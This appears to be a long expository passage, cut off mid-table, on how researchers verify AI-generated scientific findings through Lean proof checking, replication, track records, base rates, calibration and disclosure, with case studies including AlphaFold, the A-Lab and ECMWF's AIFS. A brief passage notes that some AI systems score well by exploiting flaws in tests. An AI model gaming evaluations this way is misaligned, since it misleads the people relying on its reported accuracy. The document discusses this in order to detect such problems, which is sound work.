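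The claim would have been hard to accept if judged by its source. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. The announcement did not identify the version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge, the human author, wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so he could not vouch for every step from his own understanding.

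There was also no paper to referee, because Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Several outlets reported that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later called that figure a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported, and conceded that the Lean was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Untidy code makes a proof harder to learn from, but doesn't affect whether the kernel's acceptance of it is correct.

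Mathematicians already had a list of checks, which Buzzard had published on 12 November, eight days before the release, in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wrote that Lean code contains an important signal, but that people need to test AI-written code before relying on it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the tests as four questions, which ask whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language, whether the code compiles without errors, whether the theorem it proves is the one that was stated, and whether the proof depends on a bug in the kernel. Buzzard was writing about AI-generated code in general, and he complained that nobody had systematically run these tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

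The checks on Alpöge's proof were done within about a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language. The statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declares "full confidence" in the proof and answers Buzzard's questions one by one.

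- *The statement.* It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Alpöge and Claude did not write it.
- *Compilation.* Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof file. A faulty computer or a doctored copy could hardly have produced that result everywhere.
- *The theorem proved.* Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement. This is the test that the invented twin prime proof would fail.
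- *The proof.* Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several checkers by other developers in other programming languages. So did con-leche and a second checker, con-ron, which also comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. All of them worked from the inert export.

Sutherland kept a public record of further checks. According to Head Topics, con-leche accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and the Rust checker nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes. By contrast, Alpöge said he began serious work on the problem on 6 October. A third checker, lean4lean, stopped at a preset limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised it. Sutherland also used the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is another way to test the definitions, because a subtly wrong version of the zeta function would probably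 not lead to the right equivalents.

Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right about the deductions, but it overlooks whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, every program could work perfectly and the hypothesis would still be unproved. Such an error is very unlikely, given how many people had examined and used the definition. But that evidence comes from human reading and experience, and adding more checking programs would not strengthen it.

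The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge also claimed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, on which many results in number theory depend. It makes the same prediction about the zeros of a larger family of functions, including Dirichlet L-functions, which help describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Sutherland's records cover the generalization for Dirichlet L-functions, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the main theorems use only Lean's standard axioms. Mathematicians also use the name for a conjecture about much wider classes of L-functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover this conjecture. An author whose theorem assumes "the generalized Riemann hypothesis" therefore has to check which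 version the theorem needs before dropping the assumption.

A rival proof shows what checking would have been like without formal verification. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalized hypothesis without AI. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people, using various AI models, had reported problems in the argument. The problems may be repairable. Still, months of expert reading had not settled whether the draft was correct, while the proof Alpöge released, which is far longer and much less readable, passed every formal test in a day.

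The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as open in late November. The listing reflects the prize timetable and isn't evidence of a flaw, because the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Breitner, writing on 3 December, mentions no error in the proof. A mathematician who wants to use the classical Riemann hypothesis now has stronger grounds for believing it is true than she has for most theorems in journals, whose referees rarely check every line. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects that explaining the proof will take some time.

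### Earlier proofs that were too long to check by hand

Mathematicians first faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ran for roughly 1,200 hours and showed that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. Together, these results mean that no counterexample exists.

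The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that nobody could survey this proof, meaning go through it and see that it works. Mathematicians believed the computer's part because they believed computers are reliable, which is an empirical claim. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. This did not fully answer Tymoczko's objection, because people still couldn't survey every case. But they no longer had to trust programs written for this one theorem, only a general-purpose checker that many others had used.

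Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, followed a similar course. It combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computation. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof after years of work. The lead referee said they were 99% certain. Hales then organised a project that finished formalising the proof in 2014.

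Appel, Haken and Hales all understood their own strategies and used computers for cases too numerous to check by hand. Less human understanding went into Alpöge's release, but it has better formal evidence than either of the earlier proofs had at first, because the checking came with the announcement instead of years later. Tymoczko's objection is therefore stronger here as a complaint about understanding, but weaker as a reason to doubt the theorem.

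### Replication as a check on empirical findings

For claims about deer, drugs or galaxies, which no proof-checking kernel can check, the nearest equivalent is replication, in which other researchers repeat the work and see whether they get the same result. How much of the work they repeat determines which errors they can find. For example, the ten ecologists' AI system missed deer at night and so produced a false 16% decline. Anyone who reruns their script on the saved labels, or sends the photographs through the same system again, will get the same false decline. Someone who counts the deer in the photographs by eye will find 1,000 in each period and discover the mistake. Testing whether deer avoid roads in general requires new cameras beside another road.

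Replication costs far more than running a proof checker. In *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (2021), Timothy Errington and colleagues report that they tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. None of the papers contained enough detail to design a repeat of any of the 193 experiments without asking the original researchers. An AI system that logs everything it does could remove that obstacle, but the mice, reagents and months of laboratory time would cost as much as before.

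It also settles less. Suppose a replication has an 80% chance of finding an effect if the effect is real, and a 5% chance of appearing to find it if it isn't. Success multiplies the odds that the effect is real by

$$\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16$$

and failure multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. A finding that began at even odds rises to 94% after a success and falls to 17% after a failure. Neither outcome closes the question. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant effect and only 36% of the repeats found one. Psychologists then argued for years about how many of the failures were due to false original findings and how many to differences between the studies.

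The factor of 16 also assumes that the replication does not share the original's flaws. If a second team studies deer near a new road with the same image-labelling system, and those deer also become more active at night, the system may well report another decline that never happened. If the faulty labels are as likely to produce an apparent decline as a real decline is, the factor drops to 1 and the replication adds no evidence. Researchers checking an AI-produced finding should therefore replace the AI system in at least one replication.

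### A scale of checkability

Findings can be arranged by how much of the judgement a direct check can take over from the source.

| Kind of finding | Example | How to check it | What the community still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that is easy to confirm | 8,051 = 83 × 97 | Multiply | Its own arithmetic |
| A formal proof of a vetted statement | The classical Riemann hypothesis | Compare the statement, list the axioms, run several kernels | The definitions and the checkers |
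| A proof in ordinary language | Masullo's draft | Specialists read it | The readers' skill and patience |
| An analysis of existing data | The deer count | Rerun the code and recheck a sample of the data by hand | How the data were collected, and the data outside the sample |
| A prediction that an experiment can test | The shape of one protein | Determine the shape in a laboratory | The experiment, and the source for every protein nobody has tested |
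| A claim that needs a long or costly study | A drug lowers the risk of dying over ten years | Run another trial | The source, until the trial ends |
| A claim with no independent answer | The cause of a single event in the distant past | Look for consistency with other evidence | Nearly everything |

Checks further down the table take more effort, and a favourable result is less conclusive. The community hardly needs to defer to the AI system in the upper rows, but in the lower rows it must either defer or wait.

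A single paper can contain claims from several rows. An AI system might prove a theorem about how diseases spread, fit the resulting model to hospital records and predict next winter's cases. A proof kernel can check the theorem and statisticians can rerun the fit, but no one can check the forecast until winter. Neither of the first two checks shows that the model's assumptions hold for the disease, so a community that accepts the theorem has no reason yet to accept the forecast.

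Researchers can sometimes move a finding up the table, as mathematicians do when they translate a written proof into Lean. This used to take specialists years, but Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that in September 2026 dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard, who had led a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code himself. When formalising a proof becomes this easy, a mathematical community can reasonably ask for the Lean code before it considers deferring to an AI system. Laboratory sciences can ask for data, code and a test on new cases, but they can't expect the same certainty.

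## Measuring how often the system is right

AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and laboratories have determined only a small fraction of them by experiment. A biologist may need months to check one of the others, but she can find out how close AlphaFold came on proteins with measured structures. When a community can't check findings one by one, it has to rely mostly on the system's record in cases where the answer is known.

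A track record is the full count of a source's past claims of a given kind, right and wrong. It is often easier to get for an AI system than for a human expert, because researchers can give the system a thousand test questions and few people would answer that many. For the record to be reliable, researchers have to choose the class of claims in advance, count every attempt, and note which version of the model they tested. They also need blind tests, which use cases whose answers were unavailable to both the system and its developers.

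### Choosing what to count

A single accuracy figure can combine things a system does well with things it does badly. Kosmos, an AI system built by the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites a computer analysis or a published paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) gave expert scientists 102 statements from three reports to check. Without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited, the experts ran their own analyses or searched the literature, then marked each statement as supported or refuted.

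| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals show which true rates are reasonably compatible with each count. Kosmos got about two in five synthesis statements wrong. Mitchener and colleagues think this is probably because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Synthesis statements interpret the results, so they are probably the ones other researchers would most want to build on, and the overall figure of 79.4% overstates their accuracy. But 19 synthesis statements are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and all 102 statements came from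 three reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the table suggests. A discovery in a Kosmos report typically comes with 25 claims. At the overall rate, about five of them would be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the rate which ones.

Researchers also have to agree on what counts as right. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, mixes and heats powders to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable, then identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described its first long run. According to Chemistry World, the paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%, and Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed to "very serious problems" with the analysis.

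Palgrave then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton on a full review. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. Much of the trouble was that the predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real samples, two elements often share the same positions at random, and chemists may already know that disordered version. The reviewers thought this was likely for two thirds of the claimed successes. They also argued that matching an X-ray pattern to the target isn't enough, because a known material or a mixture of known materials may fit the pattern just as well.

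In an *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team said that "new" had meant new to its prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. It removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. It also re-analysed the X-ray patterns for the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36, and found the other four inconclusive. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, contains enough detail to calculate several success rates.

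| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often did the A-Lab make its target? | 36 of 57 targets (63%) |
| How often did a single recipe work? | About 30% of 353 recipes |
| When the A-Lab reported success, how often did the team's re-analysis confirm it? | 36 of 40 times (90%) |
| How many products were new to science? | None of 43, according to Leeman and colleagues |

A chemist planning experiments needs the first two rates, while one deciding whether to trust a success reported by the A-Lab needs the third. The two teams still disagree about the third rate. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab misidentified the vast majority of its products, so they would put the rate far below 90%.

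### Counting every attempt

Mathematicians have a different problem with AI results, because they often hear only about the successes. Terence Tao has complained that developers don't report their systems' failures, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. To measure one, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed a list of 68 conjectures before testing any system. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, had posed or popularised all of them, and all were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult.

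Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, a question Erdős first asked in 1931, but that attempt was removed from the score because it had cost $405. It went over budget because OpenAI's prices were about twice what the testers had assumed.

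The testers then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved 5 of the 68 problems at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all these attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, shows that people and AI systems anywhere had solved 17 by 29 October. A journalist could therefore truthfully report that 3%, 7% or 25% of the problems had been solved, but only the 3% estimates how often a mathematician should expect a single $300 attempt at a problem like these to succeed.

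That low figure is no reason to doubt the proofs Astra did produce, because Lean had checked them. The other attempts in the benchmark run ended without an accepted proof, so they added no false theorems to the literature. A system that fails at most of what it tries can still deserve belief when it reports a result, provided that it or someone else catches its failures. A track record meant to justify deference should therefore separate the success rate from the share of the system's claims that are true.

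### How many cases are enough

Suppose researchers test a system on n independent cases and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 10%. Researchers need 300 clean cases to claim "under 1%" and 3,000 to claim "under 0.1%". A single error in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%, and researchers would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

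The formula assumes that each case is a separate test. If the ecologists who study deer near roads test their image-labelling system on 300 photographs of one deer standing in front of one camera for an hour, they have run something closer to one trial than to 300. They would learn more from 300 photographs taken by different cameras, in different seasons and at different times of day.

The same rule applies to a run of failures. A model that resolves none of 68 conjectures could still have a success rate of up to 3/68, or 4.4%, which is higher than Astra's measured 3%. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four models. Repeated attempts at the two conjectures Astra resolved are stronger evidence. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts, while the other models made eight attempts in total and failed every time.

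An average error rate treats all of a system's claims alike, but many systems also give a confidence level for each claim. Calibration is how closely those confidence levels match how often the system is right. To measure it, researchers group past claims by confidence level and count how many in each group were right. If a system gave 200 answers with 90% confidence, about 180 should be right. If only 150 are, the system is overconfident, though users can still learn to read its "90%" as 75% as long as the gap stays the same.

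Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which days to carry an umbrella. Meteorologists therefore use scores that also reward a forecaster for distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

### Why the share of true candidates matters

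An accurate system can still be wrong most of the time when it announces a discovery. Suppose it screens hypotheses about which drugs affect a disease, and flags 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. If a fraction b of all the candidates is true, the share of flagged hypotheses that are true is

$$\frac{0.90\,b}{0.90\,b + 0.05\,(1-b)}$$

Statisticians call b the base rate. Its effect is easiest to see with 10,000 candidates.

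| | If 1% of candidates are true | If 30% are true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses flagged | 90 of 100 | 2,700 of 3,000 |
| False hypotheses flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 350 of 7,000 |
| Flagged hypotheses that are true | 90 of 585 (15%) | 2,700 of 3,050 (89%) |

The system is equally good at its task in both columns. In Goldman's terms, its endorsement multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by 0.90/0.05, or 18, but a very unlikely hypothesis is still more likely to be false than true after that increase. Developers can hide this effect without meaning to. If they test the system on a set in which half the hypotheses are true, about 95% of the ones it flags will be correct. If a laboratory then uses it on very unlikely hypotheses, 85% of the ones it flags will be wrong.

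If the system flagged all of the true hypotheses instead of 90%, the share of its flagged hypotheses that are true would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 65%. The false-alarm rate is therefore the most useful figure to ask for when the system is searching among unlikely candidates.

Researchers often don't know the base rate, but they can do without it by checking a random sample of the claims the system makes in actual use. This measures the 15% or the 89% directly. They need to repeat the check if the search moves to less likely hypotheses, which may happen quickly when a system needs almost no resources to generate candidates.

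### Protein structures

Anyone who can see the answers to a test can tune a system to them, deliberately or not. To prevent this, protein scientists began the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994. Every two years, laboratories that have determined a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence and keep the structure private. Teams submit predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. By 2020 the field had about 25 years of results, collected under rules written without AlphaFold in mind.

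AlphaFold2 performed far better than any competitor in that year's trial. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, by John Jumper and colleagues (2021), reports a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Ortmann's case for relying on opaque systems rests on evidence of this kind.

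Biologists also needed to know which predictions to rely on. AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a protein a confidence score from 0 to 100. The developers describe scores above 90 as very high confidence and advise users not to interpret the shape where scores fall below 50. These scores apply only to local structure. AlphaFold may predict the shape of each half of a protein correctly but place the halves at the wrong angle to each other, so it separately estimates the error in their relative position.

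Later comparisons with experiments generally supported AlphaFold's confidence scores but also showed their limits. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with X-ray data from about a hundred crystals. The typical prediction differed from the experimental structure by about 1.0 ångström, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals differed by about 0.6. Some parts that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence still didn't fit the data. The study's title calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but don't replace them.

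Many biologists now routinely start from an AlphaFold structure, and John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold's record supports relying on these structures for the general shape of a natural protein. It gives much weaker support to a drug designer who needs the exact position of a few atoms, or to a geneticist who wants to know how one mutation changes the shape, because those are different classes of claim.

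Mathematicians have had to devise their own blind tests. Adamczewski and Bloom used open problems, whose solutions no model could have memorised. They also describe First Proof, a project that uses problems its contributors had already solved but never published. In its second round, thirty expert referees graded proofs by four AI systems without knowing their source, and for 7 of the 10 problems at least one proof received a passing grade. All of First Proof's problems are known to have solutions, but such problems are in short supply, and people have to grade every answer.

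### Weather forecasts

Every weather forecast is a blind test, because a system can't be trained on weather that hasn't happened yet. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run a machine-learning model called AIFS Single since 25 February 2025. On 1 July 2025 it added AIFS ENS, which produces a set of 51 forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes. Both run four times a day and forecast up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF still runs its older model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics, so it can compare the accuracy of both methods on the same days.

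ECMWF tested AIFS ENS before relying on it. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that its training data ended in 2023 and compare it with the physics-based ensemble from March 2024 to the end of February 2025. AIFS ENS was up to 25% better on measures of the upper atmosphere and predicted temperatures near the ground better at every forecast range. But it did worse on temperatures very high in the atmosphere, and on wind speed ten metres above the ground when they checked it against weather stations.

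Results from actual use have been similar. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* finds that the AI forecasts typically reduce errors by 5–15% in the medium range. For rain the gain is about 10%, so users get an equally good forecast half a day to a day earlier. The AI models also predict the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the physics model, but they underestimate the storms' strength. A coastal authority might therefore use AIFS to judge where a cyclone will land and the physics model to judge how strong it will be.

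The record also includes calibration. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the forecasts differ from one another by about as much as their average differs from what happens. In AIFS ENS they differ by more than that for several measures of the upper atmosphere, so it overstates the uncertainty. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because it takes its variations in starting conditions from the physics ensemble, which makes larger errors and needs a wider spread. A user who knows this can correct for it. ECMWF also publishes a list of known faults, such as traces of rain that the model predicts in deserts, usually less than 0.1 millimetres in six hours.

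AIFS is still a "black box" in much the same sense as Koskinen's examples. Forecasters accept it because they see its errors every day, broken down by region, variable and forecast range, next to those of a method they understand. Few other fields can check so many predictions so soon. If a system predicted which drugs will prevent dementia, researchers might have to wait ten years for the first result.

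### How a good record can mislead

Leaving failures unreported is the simplest way to make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system's true error rate is 1%. It has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. If a developer runs 20 such tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no mistakes, and by publishing only that one the developer can claim an error rate "under 1%" on evidence that looks sound. Readers should suspect this when a paper presents impressive examples but no list of attempts, or when a system does much worse in the first test that outsiders run. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have produced the most impressive mathematical results but disclosed little about the experiments behind them. A community can ask for a list of cases fixed in advance, as in FrontierMath Erdős, and for the full logs, which an auditor of AI-run research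 would need anyway.

A system may also have seen the answers during training. Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as a new material predicted by MatterGen, its AI system for designing materials. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that chemists first reported essentially the same material in 1971, and that it was in MatterGen's training data. The developers had compared the prediction with a database that contained the old compound, but they missed the match. Juelsholt attributes this to the way the software represents crystals. The prediction gave tantalum and chromium separate positions, while the known material mixes them. Even after the laboratory had made the mixed version, its structure looked different from the old one until Juelsholt rotated it by 90 degrees. An automatic search for exact matches can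 therefore miss an answer that was in the training data.

Researchers can usually detect leaks by dividing the test cases by date. If a model solves most problems published before its training data ended but few of those published later, it probably memorized many of the answers. Leaks will affect FrontierMath Erdős as solutions spread. Epoch AI lists 17 solved problems and says that none of the models it had evaluated by 29 October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026. It can exclude solved problems when it compares later models, but that would leave only 51 for a model trained on data up to November. Some systems also get high scores by exploiting a flaw in the test, without having seen any answers.

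A shift to new kinds of case is harder to notice, because the old record remains accurate for the old cases. In April 2025 Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Both of ECMWF's ensembles warned of a possible extreme event but predicted too little rain, and Lang and Magnusson found that the AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, fell further short. They suggest that this was partly because its grid is coarser, with points about 30 kilometres apart compared with 9 for the physics model. Such an error would barely change an average over a year of mostly ordinary weather. Researchers can look for the problem by measuring accuracy separately for different conditions, as the ecologists should have done for day and night, and by comparing new inputs with the tested ones before using the results. If the test set contains nothing similar, they have no track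 record for the new case.

Performance can also drift while the model stays the same. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee noted a small loss of skill over 12 months in AIFS and several other machine-learning models. Skill might fall because the model now fits the world less well, or only because the weather was harder to predict. To tell which, forecasters can score an unchanging reference system on the same days. If both systems get worse by the same amount, the weather is the more likely explanation.

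Each new version of a system needs its own accuracy record. ECMWF has announced version 2 of AIFS Single, which predicts ocean waves over the medium range substantially better than the physics model and adds forecasts of snow cover, so users know to start a new record. When a developer changes a model without telling anyone, users can detect the change by regularly asking the system a fixed set of questions. A sudden shift in the answers suggests that the model may have changed, but if the system's answers vary at random, users need to repeat the questions several times before the comparison means much.

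Reusing the old test to score the new version can also go wrong. According to ECMWF's technical notes, the final stage of training for version 2 of AIFS ENS used data from 2018 to 2024. Lang and Magnusson tested version 1 on the twelve months starting in March 2024, so ten of those months are no longer blind for version 2. Forecasters can collect a new set of blind cases within months. Biologists and chemists may have to pay for new experiments, though spot checks on findings they have already accepted can supply some of the cases. Until they have enough, they can keep using the tested version as long as the developer makes it available.

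## Asking what the system must disclose

An accuracy record covers a system's past answers. To judge a new finding, researchers often also need facts that only the developer or the people who ran the system have, such as how many analyses it tried before one worked. They usually ask for "transparency", but people use that word for four things, and a developer can supply one in full without the others.

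### Four kinds of transparency

The ecologists who studied deer near a new road could have asked for any of the four.

| Kind of transparency | The question it answers | In the deer study |
|---|---|---|
| Insight into the model's inner workings | What computation produced this output, and where will it stop working? | How does the network tell a deer from a bush? |
| The reasons the system states | What argument supports the finding? | Why does the system report a decline? |
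| The record of what the system did | What did it try, keep and discard? | Which photographs did it leave out, and how many comparisons did it run? |
| Access for others to rerun it | Do others get the same result, and what happens when they change the input? | How many deer does it find in 100 night photographs that all contain one? |

Only the rerun on night photographs would have exposed the ecologists' mistake directly. The system's stated reasons would have rested on the same faulty labels, and the record would have contained a correct script and a list of labels that seem correct unless someone compares them with the photographs.

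A developer that publishes its training code shows how it built the model, but not what the model learned. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often write the training algorithm themselves, yet nobody can survey everything that governs how the trained network behaves. Publishing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, lets other researchers run and test the network but gives them little insight into how it works.

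### Whether opacity rules out acceptance

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if, at that time, she does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. Koskinen's argument uses Humphreys's stronger notion, essential opacity, which means that no human being could ever know all of this.

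In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) restate the problem in terms of justification. They treat a computation as a long argument, and call it opaque to a person who can't access or can't check every step. Someone who knows how a processor works can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but not every step of a large simulation, which has far too many. If believing a result required checking every step, scientists wouldn't be justified in believing most of their simulation results.

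Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. They adapt Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't have to follow the simulation's steps, but she needs evidence that it is reliable, which can come from four sources.

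- *Verification and validation.* Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. One example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represents individual people and one that represents whole populations linked by travel.
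- *A history of successes and failures.*
- *Expert knowledge.* This is the weakest source, because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Researchers must also have reasons to think these checks are reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Computational reliabilism was built for simulations, where verification compares a program with equations that scientists wrote down beforehand. A trained neural network has no such equations, so the case for its reliability rests mostly on validation. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, nevertheless extend the theory to medical AI and argue that opaque algorithms raise fewer problems for knowledge than many scholars believe. They add that a justified belief in an algorithm's result isn't enough to justify acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might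 be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between belief and action. The gap matters for research too, because accepting a finding is an action, and if the finding is wrong, the people who build on it suffer the consequences.

Ortmann's demand for evidence of reliability in the given context is close to computational reliabilism. Both allow a community to accept results from a system that nobody understands, but leave the community dependent on whoever holds the test results. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. If he is right, partial disclosure is worth having even when full insight is impossible.

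### When the system only suggests what to test

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) instead draws on philosophers' distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. It argues that an AI system's opacity does no harm if the system only helps scientists arrive at the idea.

One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A further analysis showed that three of the geometric properties did most of the work. The mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, found examples that broke it, and revised it into a theorem that they could prove. For every hyperbolic knot K,

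$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c \,\text{vol}(K)\, \text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here σ is the signature, slope is a new quantity calculated from the three properties, c is a constant, and vol and inj measure the size and tightness of the space around the knot. Neither the theorem nor its proof refers to the network, so a mathematician who distrusts neural networks has no reason to doubt the result.

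In his other case, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur much better than the existing theory did, scoring 0.85 against the theory's 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Geophysicists then searched for known physical quantities that matched the network's predictions. They found three that explained nearly all of the variation in those predictions, none of which they had previously considered relevant. The improved theory must be justified by its own physical reasoning and its own predictions.

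Duede concedes that opacity matters once scientists treat the output itself as the finding, as they do with predicted protein structures. His argument also doesn't cover the ideas a system never suggests. If a laboratory tests only what the system proposes, it may miss a class of true hypotheses that the system ranks too low.

### A record that covers only easier problems

These positions lead to different advice when a system's reliability is known only for easier problems than the one at hand. Suppose an AI system predicts the most stable shape of a molecule. Chemists can find this shape by exhaustive calculation for molecules of up to 20 atoms, so they test the system on 3,000 of those.

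| Atoms in the molecule | Correct predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 995 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
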